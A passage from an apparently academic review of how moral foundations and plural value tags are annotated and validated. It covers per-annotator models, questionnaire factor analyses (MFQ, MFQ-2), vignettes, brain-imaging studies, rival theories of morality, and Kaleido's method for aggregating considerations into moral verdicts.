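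Ren and colleagues connect their results to a distinction in moral psychology between the "individualising" foundations (care and fairness), which people across the political spectrum endorse, and the "binding" ones (loyalty, authority and purity), which fewer people endorse. Averaged over virtue and vice, excluding the "absent" answer, separate weights raised scores by 19.9 points for authority and 19.3 for purity, against 6.8 for fairness. But loyalty gained only slightly more than care (11.4 against 10.4), and the harm label gained more than either the loyalty or the betrayal label. Authority and purity also started with the lowest scores, so they had the most room to improve.

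### Whether the layer learned an outlook or a topic

Much of what the biases capture is how often each annotator uses each label. Ren and colleagues replaced the biases with a ratio calculated directly from the data: how often an annotator used a label, divided by how often all annotators used it. Performance was comparable. They point out that the learned biases differ in size from these ratios, and infer that the biases contain meaningful structure beyond label frequency. The difference is weak evidence for this because it doesn't improve the predictions.

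An annotator's label frequencies also depend on which tweets the annotator read. The average annotator labelled about a seventh of the corpus, which covers seven topics, and Ren and colleagues found several clusters of annotators who had mostly read the same material. The topics differ widely in how often each foundation occurs. Someone who read mainly hurricane tweets would presumably mark care more often than someone with identical values who read mainly election tweets. A bias learned from an annotator's labels could therefore partly reflect the topics that person read.

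Ren and colleagues report no control for topic. They pooled all seven topics for each foundation, and the frequency comparison has the same weakness because it divides each person's rate by the rate for the whole corpus. The lack of a topic control probably doesn't explain the entire gain, however. A tweet's wording often reveals its topic, so BERT could already adjust for many of these differences without an annotator layer.

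Annotators 5, 6, 7 and 8, who belong to the same cluster, read similar tweets, so differences between their labels are hard to attribute to topic. Two of them tended to leave both care and fairness unmarked. The other two both favoured harm over care, but on fairness one leaned towards "absent" and the other away from it. However, this compares only four people, and each difference could still come from an annotator's own interpretation of the manual.

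Another result suggests that the larger layer learned something tied to topic. To produce a single label for each tweet, Ren and colleagues had the model predict all 23 annotators' answers and averaged the probabilities. The version with only separate biases matched the merged labels about as well as an ordinary BERT model trained on them, but the version with separate weights did substantially worse. They explain that it had to predict annotators' answers to tweets very unlike those the annotators had labelled. A moral outlook should carry over at least partly from one topic to another, so a layer that had learned one should have done better. This is only a hint, because the weights may also have been unreliable for lack of data.

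Shuffling annotators' identities within each topic and retraining the model would show how much of the gain from using those identities is due to topic, since any gain that remained could not come from individual differences. Predicting each annotator's answers on a whole topic left out of their training data would be a harder test, and a better one of moral outlook.

The number of annotators is also uncertain. Ren and colleagues count 23, while Hoover and colleagues describe 13 in the corpus paper. Ren and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. Perhaps the corpus paper covers only some of the annotators, or perhaps some people had more than one identifier. If people got a new identifier for a new topic, the layer would treat one person as several, and the differences between those "annotators" would be entirely due to topic or the passage of time.

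### Comparing labels with the annotators' own values

The most direct test of the moral outlook explanation would compare annotators' labels with their politics or their answers to a moral questionnaire. Ren and colleagues couldn't do this because they lacked that information about the Twitter annotators. Trager and colleagues collected it for the Reddit corpus, along with details such as religion, age and family income, and they share it on request so that others can study its effect on the labels.

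Even with this information, the corpora have too few annotators to give a convincing answer. With five people, a correlation between conservatism and use of the purity tag would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 13 people, the threshold is about 0.55. In addition, few of the Twitter annotators were conservative.

Research on other labelling tasks suggests that broad background categories would explain little of the disagreement over moral foundations. Ren and colleagues cite Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), who found that models given annotators' background details often improved by learning the habits of individuals rather than patterns shared by a demographic group. Annotators' attitudes may explain more. In a 2024 study of sexism labels led by A. Jiang, attitudes to sexism predicted annotators' labels better than demographic traits did.

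Trager and colleagues also tried to predict how individual annotators would label Reddit comments, by showing language models 10 to 30 comments that the annotator had labelled. They compared this with giving the models the manual's definitions. They report modest gains from personalisation in the body of the paper, mainly for annotators who often disagreed with the majority, but call the study inconclusive in the appendix.

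The result depends on the measure, so the appendix is the better guide. The Jaccard score is the number of tags that the predicted and actual sets share, divided by the number of tags in either. On the majority labels, the best model with examples scored 0.72 on this measure, and the best with definitions scored 0.63. But most comments have no foundation tag, so a model can score well by tagging very little. Scores on macro F1, which gives rare tags more influence, were higher with definitions (0.35) than with examples (0.30). GPT-OSS, the strongest model on macro F1, predicted only one annotator's labels better from examples than from definitions.

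Examples also teach a model how the task works in general, so better scores don't necessarily mean that it has learned an annotator's moral outlook. The models' Jaccard scores also improved with more examples on the majority labels, which don't represent any one person's outlook. Giving a model one annotator's examples and testing it on another's labels would separate the two effects.

### Predicting how one person interprets values

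In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) examined whether labels not directly about values give clues to a person's interpretation. Five computer science students labelled 50 short texts in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices about energy policy. The students marked which human values, such as achievement or tradition, each text expressed, as well as its sentiment, emotions, argument and topic (SEAT).

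The students' kappa was 0.01 for values, which is almost exactly chance agreement, and 0.51 for topic. Since the same people labelled the same texts, general inattention is unlikely to explain the disagreement about values. Unclear categories are a good candidate, because the students chose from 54 detailed values (which the researchers later grouped into 20) and only one student knew the task well. The instructions also told the students to judge from their own perspectives.

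Dobrinoiu and colleagues then used a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict each student's value labels. The model's average F1 was 0.217 when it was given only the text and the list of values, and about 0.35 when it was also given the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for that text and nine similar ones. Adding only one kind of label generally didn't help. The best result, 0.444, was for the student who knew the task well, possibly because that student labelled more systematically.

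The researchers interpret the improvement as a sign that the four kinds of label capture something about how a person reads. But a summary of the argument and a note on its emotions also give the model more information about the text, which might help it predict anyone's answer. The researchers didn't test whether the model could predict one student's answers from another student's labels, so the study can't separate information about the reader from information about the text. They acknowledge that five annotators and 50 texts are too few to generalise from.

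### Describing a rater in words

Value profiles describe a person's apparent values in words, which makes them easier to inspect than a list of weights. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read some of a person's earlier ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model used the description to predict that person's ratings of new items. The researchers trained the second model on half the raters and tested it on the other half. It could therefore predict ratings by people outside its training data, which the annotator layer of Ren and colleagues can't do.

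They measured how useful a description *V* is by how much it reduces the model's average prediction error:

*I*(*V*) = *H*(no information) − *H*(*V*)

*H* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the rating the person chose. Suppose a model gives that rating a probability of 0.50 with no information about the rater, 0.60 with the rater's earlier ratings, and 0.57 with only the profile. *H* falls from 0.69 to 0.51 with the ratings and to 0.56 with the profile, so the profile keeps about 72% of the useful information in the ratings.

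On the four larger datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the earlier ratings. This doesn't mean that profiles explain 70% of the disagreement between people. Demographic details helped little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party politics predicted a good deal. In that survey and in a dataset of toxicity ratings, sorting people into two groups by their profiles kept more than half of the useful information.

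The 4,500 "raters" in ValuePrism, one of the four datasets, appear to be the dataset's values, such as honesty, each treated as if it were a person who supports or opposes various acts. GPT-4 wrote those answers, so this part of the study isn't evidence about human disagreement. The human data concern political opinions, hate speech and toxicity, not moral tags.

For human raters, the profiles have the same weakness as the annotator layer, because they are inferred from the ratings they are meant to explain. A language model asked which values explain someone's ratings will name some, even if the person merely interprets "toxic" narrowly. For example, it might write that the person cares about free speech. The profile could predict later ratings well and still be wrong about the reason for them. Profiles written by the raters themselves or based on a separate questionnaire would be better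 evidence, and Sorensen and colleagues mention surveys as an alternative source.

All these methods also assume that people are fairly consistent. Sorensen notes in the dissertation that values vary within individuals as well as between them, so an annotator who changes an answer isn't necessarily being careless. Asking annotators to label some posts again after a few weeks, and to explain any changes, would help show whether the changes came from carelessness or from variation in their values.

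### What is lost when votes are merged

The evidence suggests that annotators disagree for several reasons. Much of the disagreement is too predictable to be random error, the material affects which foundations annotators agree on, and some annotators have different labelling habits even when they read similar tweets. Nobody has yet shown how much of the disagreement comes from moral outlook, and merging the votes discards the differences needed to find out.

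Suppose four people read a comment about a woman who lied to protect her brother. Two tag only care and two tag only loyalty. If a tag needs half the votes to be kept, the merged record contains both tags, just as it would if all four people had tagged both. The record therefore does not show whether each reader recognised a conflict between care and loyalty or each recorded only one of the two concerns. It would also leave out a purity tag added by only one of the four.

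A record that combines annotators' answers into one list can hold several considerations at once, but it doesn't show which annotator saw which. ValuePrism also lacks this information, because GPT-4 wrote one list per situation and there were no individual votes to keep. A dataset that keeps every annotator's verdict shows that people differ, but not why.

Keeping each annotator's labels would preserve both kinds of plurality, and Ren and colleagues could do their work only because the Twitter corpus had kept them. But unmerged labels include everyone's mistakes, and a user who needs one answer per post still has to combine them. Whether a benchmark scores individual or merged labels also affects which model looks best. The version with separate weights was the most accurate of the three at predicting individual annotators' labels and the least accurate at predicting the merged label.

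## Psychological tests of the categories

Agreement between annotators does not establish that a category corresponds to something real in moral thinking, and disagreement does not rule it out, since enough training can produce agreement even on a category invented for a manual. Psychologists have tested the moral foundations by asking people which principles they hold, having them judge short descriptions of bad behaviour, and scanning their brains while they judged.

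### What a questionnaire can show

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 scored items, six for each of the five foundations. For half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral decisions, such as whether someone was cruel. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as "I am proud of my country's history", which counts towards the loyalty score.

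If the foundations are separate concerns, people who score high on one loyalty item should tend to score high on the other loyalty items, and less reliably on the care items. Factor analysis tests for such patterns. It models a person's answer *x* to an item as

*x* = τ + λ*f* + *e*

Here *f* is how much the person cares about loyalty (the factor), λ is how closely the item tracks that concern (the loading), τ is the expected answer when *f* is zero (the intercept), and *e* is everything else. With standardised answers, two items that load on the same factor at 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they load on different factors that correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation is half that, 0.21. A five-factor model of the MFQ predicts a correlation in this way for each of the 435 pairs of items.

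Researchers use two main indices to judge how well the predictions match the answers. The comparative fit index is

CFI = 1 − (χ²ₘ − dfₘ) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where χ² measures the gap between predicted and observed answers, df is the model's degrees of freedom, *m* marks the model under test and 0 marks a baseline model in which no items correlate. A CFI of 0.82 means that the model removes 82% of the baseline's excess misfit. The usual minimum is 0.95. The other index, RMSEA, spreads the remaining misfit over the degrees of freedom and the sample size, and should usually be no higher than 0.06.

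Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the items work the same way in each group. The weakest form requires only that the same items go with the same factors. A stronger form also requires equal loadings, and the scalar form requires equal intercepts too. Without scalar invariance, a difference in average scores may come from the items rather than the people. For example, a Black American might be as loyal to his groups as a white American but agree less with an item about being proud of his country's history, because of what that history contains. His score would then understate his loyalty.

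Factor analysis detects differences between people, so it can miss the differences between cases that tags are meant to mark. If the people who object most strongly to a punch also object most strongly to a rigged exam, care and fairness will look like a single factor, even though almost everyone can tell the two cases apart.

### Five foundations that seldom fit

Jesse Graham and colleagues tested the Moral Foundations Questionnaire online on 34,476 people, mostly in Western countries. A model with five correlated factors fit the data better than the alternatives, but while its RMSEA was good (0.046), its CFI was poor (0.824). *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) collects the results of this and later studies.

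| Sample | People | Items | CFI of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, online | 26,014 | All 30 | 0.824 |
| New Zealand, national | 3,994 | All 30 | 0.829 |
| Turkey | 1,432 | All 30 | 0.850 |
| Finland, national | 874 | All 30 | 0.749 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | All 30 | 0.681 |
| Sweden, students | 540 | All 30 | 0.679 |
| 27 countries | 8,055 | Short form, 20 items | 0.853 |
| Western countries | 4,971 | Relevance items only | 0.940 |
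| Non-Western countries | 1,997 | Relevance items only | 0.940 |

No sample reaches 0.95. The fit is as poor for the Swedish students as for the South Koreans, so the problem isn't confined to non-Western countries. The relevance items alone come close to 0.95, which suggests that some of the misfit comes from combining two question formats.

The number of factors is also in doubt. In the 27-country study, Iurino and Saucier found five factors, but the items did not group as the theory predicts. Other researchers found only two factors, whose structure differed between the United States and Australia. When Harper and Rhodes added liberty items in Britain, three factors (traditionalism, compassion and liberty) fit better than six. Zakharin and Bates (2024), in *Correction*, changed their table to list three factors as the best model for that study too, with a CFI of 0.87.

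Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. Davis and colleagues gave the MFQ to Black and white Americans and did not find support for scalar invariance. A later meta-analysis found that the foundations barely correlate with political orientation in Black samples, although their link to politics is the theory's best-known finding.

To fix the five-foundation model, Zakharin and Bates used answers from 2,039 people in the UK to build one with seven foundations. Care and fairness stayed as they were. Loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, purity split into bodily purity and sanctity, and authority narrowed to hierarchy. The model also has broader factors, including one for a general tendency to agree and one for a left-right "tilt". It fitted well in the UK sample and in four others, including American, Australian and Chinese ones.

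A model with this many parts can fit any dataset more easily, so the replications are stronger evidence than the fit itself. But the five binding foundations are measured with the same 18 items that previously measured three, an average of fewer than four items each. The seven foundations may partly reflect which statements the questionnaire happened to include.

### Splitting fairness in the MFQ-2

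Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) responded to these problems with a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The MFQ-2 has 36 items, six for each of six foundations, and people answer every item by rating how well it describes them. The foundations are the six used in the Reddit corpus, with fairness split into equality and proportionality.

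The researchers developed the MFQ-2 items with 3,360 people in five populations and tested them on 3,902 people in 19 others. A third study, with 1,410 people, found that the MFQ-2 predicted related attitudes better than the original did. To compare populations, the researchers used alignment, which requires loadings and intercepts to be only approximately equal. This standard is reasonable for so many populations, but weaker than scalar invariance, which requires exact equality. The second study had only about 205 people per population, a small sample for estimating a 36-item model separately in each.

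The relations among the foundations varied between populations, so a foundation closely tied to the rest in one place could be peripheral elsewhere. Atari and colleagues see this as support for pluralism. The variation also means that a tag like "loyalty" may have different associations in different countries, even where people answer the loyalty items consistently.

The two Edinburgh psychologists who had rebuilt the original questionnaire then tested the new one, the MFQ-2, and reported a validation and replication in 2023. Their support counts for more than a sympathetic team's would, because they had found the five-factor version inadequate. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin cite this replication to support their recommendation of the MFQ-2.

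In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) plan to give a German translation of the questionnaire to about 1,200 people and check its factor structure and invariance. They published the plan before collecting results, so they can't quietly choose whichever model fits.

### Sorting one-sentence violations

The Moral Foundations Vignettes, published in 2015, present cases instead of principles. Each of the 132 scenarios is 14 to 17 words long, begins with "You see" and describes an act that violates one foundation. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a Polish study that used 21 of them, gives these examples: a zoo trainer jabs a dolphin to make it perform (care), a boy jumps a queue because his friend works there (fairness), and a morgue employee eats pizza off a corpse (purity). In the loyalty example, an American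 ambassador in Britain jokes about how stupid Americans are. The Polish team changed him to a Polish ambassador in Germany.

The developers showed 616 American adults aged 18 to 40 about 15 scenarios each, so roughly 30 people rated each scenario. Participants rated how wrong the act was and chose the main reason from a list of six foundations (the original five and liberty), or said that it wasn't wrong. The list used different wording from the scenarios so that people could not simply match words.

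Respondents sorted the final set of scenarios fairly well. On average, 69% of them chose the intended reason for the care violations, the lowest figure for any foundation. For the control scenarios, which described odd but innocent acts such as drinking coffee with a spoon, 94% said nothing was morally wrong.

These rates overstate how neatly moral situations divide into foundations, because the developers dropped or rewrote any vignette for which fewer than 60% of raters chose the intended foundation or at least 20% chose some other one. They had also written the scenarios to keep the foundations apart. Care violations involved strangers, to keep loyalty out, and fairness violations did not involve defying a boss. The results show that people can recognise clear examples of each foundation, but not that ordinary cases fall under only one. *‘It’s not just immoral!’* builds on the view that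 a single act can break several foundations at once, but most of its 61 scenarios also target a single foundation because it borrows heavily from the vignettes.

Asking for the main reason also hides secondary ones. If 69% of raters choose care and the others choose something else, they may all have noticed two concerns and ranked them differently. Plural tags would need a question that lets people choose more than one reason.

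In a second study, 416 people rated the wrongness of all the scenarios, without giving reasons. An exploratory factor analysis, which derives groups from the ratings instead of testing preset ones, produced nine factors, seven of them interpretable. Loyalty, authority, fairness and purity each had one factor. Care split into two, emotional harm and physical harm, with the physical harm mostly to animals. The liberty factor covered only coercion by parents, husbands and boyfriends, not by bosses or teachers.

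Some fairness scenarios also loaded on authority, mostly those in which children or students deceived an authority figure. Deception therefore has no fixed category here, just as it has none in the Twitter and Reddit manuals.

The developers then specified eight factors in advance, separating physical harm to people from harm to animals, and got a good RMSEA of 0.047. But the original MFQ had nearly the same RMSEA and a poor CFI, so RMSEA alone is weak evidence of good fit. Ninety of the 132 vignettes passed both the sorting test and the factor analysis.

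### Endorsing a principle and judging a case

Someone can rate loyalty as highly relevant to morality and still not mind when an ambassador makes a disloyal joke. Graham and colleagues recognised this gap, describing relevance ratings as people's "self-theories about moral judgment" rather than a record of how they judge.

The 416 people in the second vignette study also completed the MFQ. Each foundation's MFQ score predicted judgments of the matching vignettes better than the other MFQ scores did. The standardised coefficients ranged from 0.24 to 0.47, meaning that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a foundation judged violations of it 0.24 to 0.47 standard deviations more harshly, other scores being equal. Even so, two people who endorse a principle equally may judge breaches of it very differently.

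The gap also appears when liberals and conservatives are compared. Conservatives scored lower than liberals on fairness in the MFQ, but the two groups' judgments of the fairness vignettes didn't differ. The developers suspect this is because the vignettes are about cheating and free riding, whereas several MFQ items concern equality. Atari and colleagues later made the same distinction by splitting fairness into equality and proportionality.

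Abstract items also leave readers to imagine whose authority or which group is meant. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* compared versions of questionnaire items and vignettes that named liberals or conservatives as the target, and found that the influence of people's own politics depended on which group was named. Some of the familiar difference between liberals and conservatives may therefore come from whom they picture when they answer.

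Nunes and colleagues (2024) found this gap in two language models too. They gave each model both the MFQ and the vignettes, and its answers were fairly consistent within either test but contradicted each other across the two. A model's questionnaire answers are thus poor evidence of the considerations it would use in judging the lie to the friend.

A tag on a situation is more like a vignette judgment than an MFQ item. But the vignette raters picked their reason from a list after deciding how wrong the act was, so they may have used the category to reach the judgment or found it a convenient description afterwards.

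### What brain scans add

If people process different kinds of wrong differently, their brain activity might differ even when they aren't asked to explain their judgments. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 64 people who rated vignettes from six moral foundations, with breaches of non-moral social norms as a control.

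The first analysis compared brain activity for moral violations with activity for breaches of norms. Violations of every foundation more strongly activated areas that also serve theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and intend, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. In the second analysis, a classifier trained on fine-grained patterns of activity across the brain could identify which foundation a person was judging.

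Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose argument against a unified morality appeared earlier, is one of the paper's authors, but the results give some support to both sides. In UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, Hopp says that monism and pluralism can be compatible, because the different moral judgments activate the same brain regions in different patterns. He compares this to a brain area that responds to both faces and houses, with a different pattern for each.

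The control condition weakens the first result somewhat. In the original vignette ratings, the norm breaches provoked far less emotion than the moral violations (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 1.6 to 2.3), so some of the extra activity could come from stronger feelings or closer attention rather than from moral judgment.

The second result has a related weakness. The vignettes are alike in length and grammar, but their subject matter differs by foundation. The authority vignettes mention bosses, judges and teachers, and every purity vignette includes something physically disgusting. The average wrongness ratings also differ, from 2.0 for loyalty to 2.8 for purity. A classifier could use any of these differences. Lauer (2025), in *MoralNet*, showed 30 people images from ten moral categories and could distinguish every pair of categories using activity in the occipital lobe alone. That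 region mainly processes vision, so the classifier may have detected how the images looked rather than how people judged them morally.

A harder test would be to train the classifier on betrayals of families, for example, and test it on betrayals of countries. If it still recognised loyalty, subject matter would be a less likely explanation for its accuracy.

An earlier, smaller study using the same vignettes had less clear results. Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, scanned 27 people and looked for patterns of brain activity that varied with the type of violation but not with each other. They stated beforehand that the strongest support for the theory would be one pattern per foundation, and the next strongest would be a split between the individualising foundations (care and fairness) and the binding ones (loyalty,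 authority and purity).

They found neither, but two significant patterns distinguished purity, loyalty, physical harm and fairness in ways that the theory doesn't predict. A direct comparison of individualising with binding foundations was not significant (*p* = 0.138) until they left out authority (*p* = 0.019). They conclude that authority works differently from loyalty and purity in the brain.

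That conclusion is tentative because they chose the second comparison after seeing the pattern in the same data, which makes a low *p*-value easier to get. They acknowledge that with 27 people they may also have missed real differences. The larger study found more activity for the binding foundations as a group in brain areas that process other people's actions. Its senior author, René Weber, was surprised at how well the two-way grouping held up.

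Khoudary and colleagues also point out that failing to find separate patterns in brain imaging would not count against the theory. The theory is about how the mind is organised, and its developers deny that foundations are spots in the brain. This is fair, though it makes imaging a one-sided test that can support the theory but not weaken it.

The samples also need to be broader. Most participants in the 2023 study were young adults from one university community, according to PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023). Hopp, Youk and colleagues have since pooled four studies from several countries, with 152 people in total. The larger sample will give researchers more power to detect small differences, but all the participants judged the same vignettes, so any flaw in the vignettes affects all four studies.

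Less artificial material may produce different categories. Chen (2025) scanned people who watched a feature film without being asked to judge anything. An analysis of the film's moral ratings yielded four dimensions: virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. The last two look like authority and its violation, while the other foundations seem to have merged into general good and bad. One film covers only part of moral life, and its plot may have given viewers little reason to separate care from fairness. Still, the foundations look most distinct in studies whose materials separate them.

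### Whether everything comes down to harm

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein hold that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm. In their theory of dyadic morality, people compare an act with a template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The closer the act seems to the template, the more immoral it seems. The harm need not be objective, and the victim can be a soul, a tradition or society at large. On this view, people disagree about a purity case because they differ on whether it hurts anyone.

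Foundations theorists had long used acts that seem to hurt nobody, such as eating a pet dog that died in an accident, to argue that people condemn some things without seeing harm. In one MFQ item, quoted in *Future of nature, our future*, respondents judge whether people should avoid disgusting acts "even if no one is harmed". Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) replied in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* that people do see victims in such acts, and see more of them when they must answer quickly. If people only thought up these victims later as excuses, they should have seen fewer when they had less time.

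In *Impure or Just Weird?*, Gray and Keeney (2015) criticised the scenarios used to compare judgments of harm and impurity. Studies had usually represented harm with acts like murder and abuse, and impurity with acts like having sex with a dead chicken. Gray and Keeney found that the impure acts were both stranger and less severe. Strangeness or severity could therefore explain why people judge the two kinds of act differently, without the need for purity as a category.

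Graham replied the same year that these two factors don't explain away the differences. Foundations theorists can also cite the earlier Young and Saxe (2011), in which people excused accidental harm more readily than accidental impurity, such as incest between siblings who didn't know they were related. A theory based on an intentional agent doesn't easily explain this result, since on that theory ignorance should excuse both. But strangeness could still be part of the reason, because unwitting incest is much stranger than an ordinary accident.

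The vignettes partly address the criticism. Their purity violations are the most severe of any foundation instead of the least, and raters found violations of every foundation fairly uncommon. But at least one purity scenario, in which someone eats pizza off a corpse, is still bizarre. The developers also left out desecration of flags and churches, so their purity scenarios test disgust more than sanctity.

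Another problem with the harm theory is that it explains all moral judgments only by defining harm very broadly. If damage to tradition counts as harm, then violations of loyalty, authority and purity are harms by definition, and researchers would still need to say which kind of harm a person has in mind. Dataset labellers could therefore keep the foundations as subtypes of harm, even if Gray and Schein are right about how people reach their judgments.

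### Cooperation and basic values

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry bases his theory of morality as cooperation on the problems that morality might have evolved to solve. The theory lists seven kinds of good behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting what others possess. According to Zakharin and Bates, Curry objects that moral foundations theory omits some of these, such as heroism, combines others, and includes care and purity, which he doesn't regard as moral domains.

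Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments of the seven cooperative behaviours. They found 962, and in all but one case the society considered the behaviour good. This evidence covers a broader range of cultures than most questionnaires do. But agreement that bravery and generosity are both good doesn't show that people think of them as separate categories. The search was also limited to cooperative behaviour, so it couldn't find moral values unrelated to cooperation.

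The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as goals that guide people's lives across situations. He listed ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Surveys in dozens of countries ask people how important each is to them. Based on the answers, the values can be arranged roughly in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, so the borders between the ten values are partly a matter of convenience. As in ValuePrism, many of the values aren't specifically moral.

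The lie to protect a friend's feelings would get different tags under each scheme. This is an illustration, since nobody has tagged the case under all of the schemes.

| Scheme | In favour of the lie | Against the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Original foundations | Care | Fairness or loyalty, depending on the manual |
| MFQ-2 foundations | Care | No clear category; perhaps loyalty |
| Perceived harm | The truth would hurt the friend | Deception may damage the friend or the friendship |
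| Morality as cooperation | Standing by an ally | Breaking the trust that exchange depends on |
| Schwartz's values | Benevolence | Benevolence, which includes honesty |
| ValuePrism | The friend's well-being | Honesty |

Schwartz counts honesty towards people one is close to as part of benevolence, so his scheme puts both sides of the conflict in one category, as does the harm theory. With either scheme, a tag that recorded only relevance would make the lie appear to involve a single consideration. The tag would show the conflict only if it also recorded valence or named the victim. ValuePrism separates the two sides because its labels are much narrower, but it has thousands of them.

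### Values, rights and duties

No published study appears to test whether people separate values, rights and duties the way ValuePrism's prompt to GPT-4 did. ValuePrism's raters judged whether each item was relevant and whether it counted for or against the action, but not whether an item listed as a duty was actually a duty.

The psychological scheme closest to ValuePrism's categories is probably Richard Shweder's three ethics. Autonomy covers harm, rights and justice, community covers duty and hierarchy, and divinity covers purity and the sacred. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a Dutch study, included the scheme as a three-factor alternative to the five foundations. But Shweder groups concerns by what they protect, while ValuePrism groups them by the form they take, such as a duty. A duty not to hurt a stranger would fall under autonomy in his scheme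 and under duties in ValuePrism. Evidence for either scheme would therefore do little to support the other.

Researchers could test the split with the vignette method, by giving people unlabeled reasons, such as "she deserves to know" or "honesty matters", and asking which of the three kinds each belongs to. But sorting alone would mostly test vocabulary, because people can know the difference between the words "right" and "duty" without treating rights and duties differently when they make a judgment.

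A more informative test would change the case in a way that should affect only some of the three labels. Suppose the friend says in advance, "If my speech is bad, don't tell me." He has waived any right to the truth and perhaps released the other person from a duty to tell it, but honesty could still matter as a value. If people's ratings of the right and the duty fell but their rating of honesty did not, the three labels would correspond to a difference in how people think. If all three ratings fell together, ValuePrism would be recording one consideration in three grammatical forms.

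## Predicting moral verdicts from plural tags

Another test of plural tags is how well they predict people's judgments. Sorensen and colleagues designed Kaleido to list considerations rather than give verdicts. In 2023 they added a formula that turns its lists into verdicts and tested it on norm labels.

### Adding up the considerations

For an action *a*, the verdict is a sum over all the considerations *v* that Kaleido lists:

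*V*(*a*) = Σ *R*(*v* | *a*) × *V*(*v* | *a*)

*R* is Kaleido's relevance score. The valence *V*(*v* | *a*) consists of three probabilities, for "supports", "opposes" and "either", so the sum produces three totals. In the paper's appendix, the researchers use the probability of "supports" as the probability that an act is good, and the probability of "opposes" as the probability that it is bad. Their published code returns all three totals. Dividing each total by the sum of the three gives percentages.

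Here is the calculation for the lie to protect a friend's feelings, with three considerations and invented numbers.

| Consideration | Relevance | Valence (supports, opposes, either) | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.810 | 0.045 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.680 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Trust | 0.6 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.420 | 0.120 |
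| Total | | | 0.785 | 1.270 | 0.245 |
| Share | | | 34% | 55% | 11% |

The lie comes out as wrong. If a user removes honesty, the shares become 53% supports, 33% opposes and 14% either, and the lie comes out as acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues present this as an advantage, because users can see what each consideration contributed and give zero weight to any they don't want to count. But the tags don't determine the right weight, and the verdict changes once honesty counts for less than about 37% of its original weight.

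The formula weights each consideration by its relevance score, which only measures how likely the consideration is to belong on the list. In an example that Sorensen and colleagues publish with their code, Kaleido lists eight considerations for biking to work instead of driving, all with relevance scores between 0.98 and 1.00. With weights this similar, the formula does little more than add up the valences. For this list it gives 68% supports, 9% opposes and 23% either. More than half of the support comes from three considerations about the environment: a duty to be environmentally responsible, environmental sustainability, and a right to a clean environment. Convenience, the only consideration that mostly opposes biking, counts once. In the lie example, adding a "duty to tell the truth" with the same numbers as honesty would raise opposition from 55% to 65%.

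A consideration in favour of an act can also be a sign that the act is wrong. Sorensen and colleagues used Delphi to rate the situations in ValuePrism and looked for considerations that tended to occur with each verdict. When GPT-4 listed deterrence or a duty to follow orders in favour of an act, Delphi rated the act as bad at least half the time. This makes sense, because people seldom mention orders unless an act needs defending. The formula still counts the duty as support. These verdicts came from a model, so the pattern still needs checking against human judgments.

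Adding also assumes that enough small considerations can outweigh any large one. If Marco refuses to be kissed, most people would say his refusal settles the matter. But in the formula, his refusal is one term among several, and affection can help cancel it out.

### How the verdicts compared with Delphi's

The Norm Bank's judgments of acts come from four sources. Sorensen and colleagues tested the formula on each zero-shot, without training it on any of the labels. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels. The "most common answer" column shows what a model would score by always giving that answer.

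| Source | Kaleido | Kaleido, recalibrated | Most common answer | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased or offensive posts | 64.4 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense items | 77.9 | 78.0 | 51.6 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 75.4 | 76.2 | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry | 48.2 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 78.0 |

Kaleido did fairly well on ETHICS and Moral Stories, where every act is labeled good or bad and the researchers set the "either" total to zero. The other two sources also have a neutral class, and on those Kaleido did barely better than always guessing the most common answer.

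The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on labelled examples to convert Kaleido's output into the dataset's classes. This raised the Social Chemistry score by 14.8 points and the score for offensive posts by 4.9, but hardly changed the other two. Kaleido's totals evidently contained more information about the workers' verdicts than the raw formula extracted. Perhaps Kaleido produced considerations for or against acts that the workers judged neutral.

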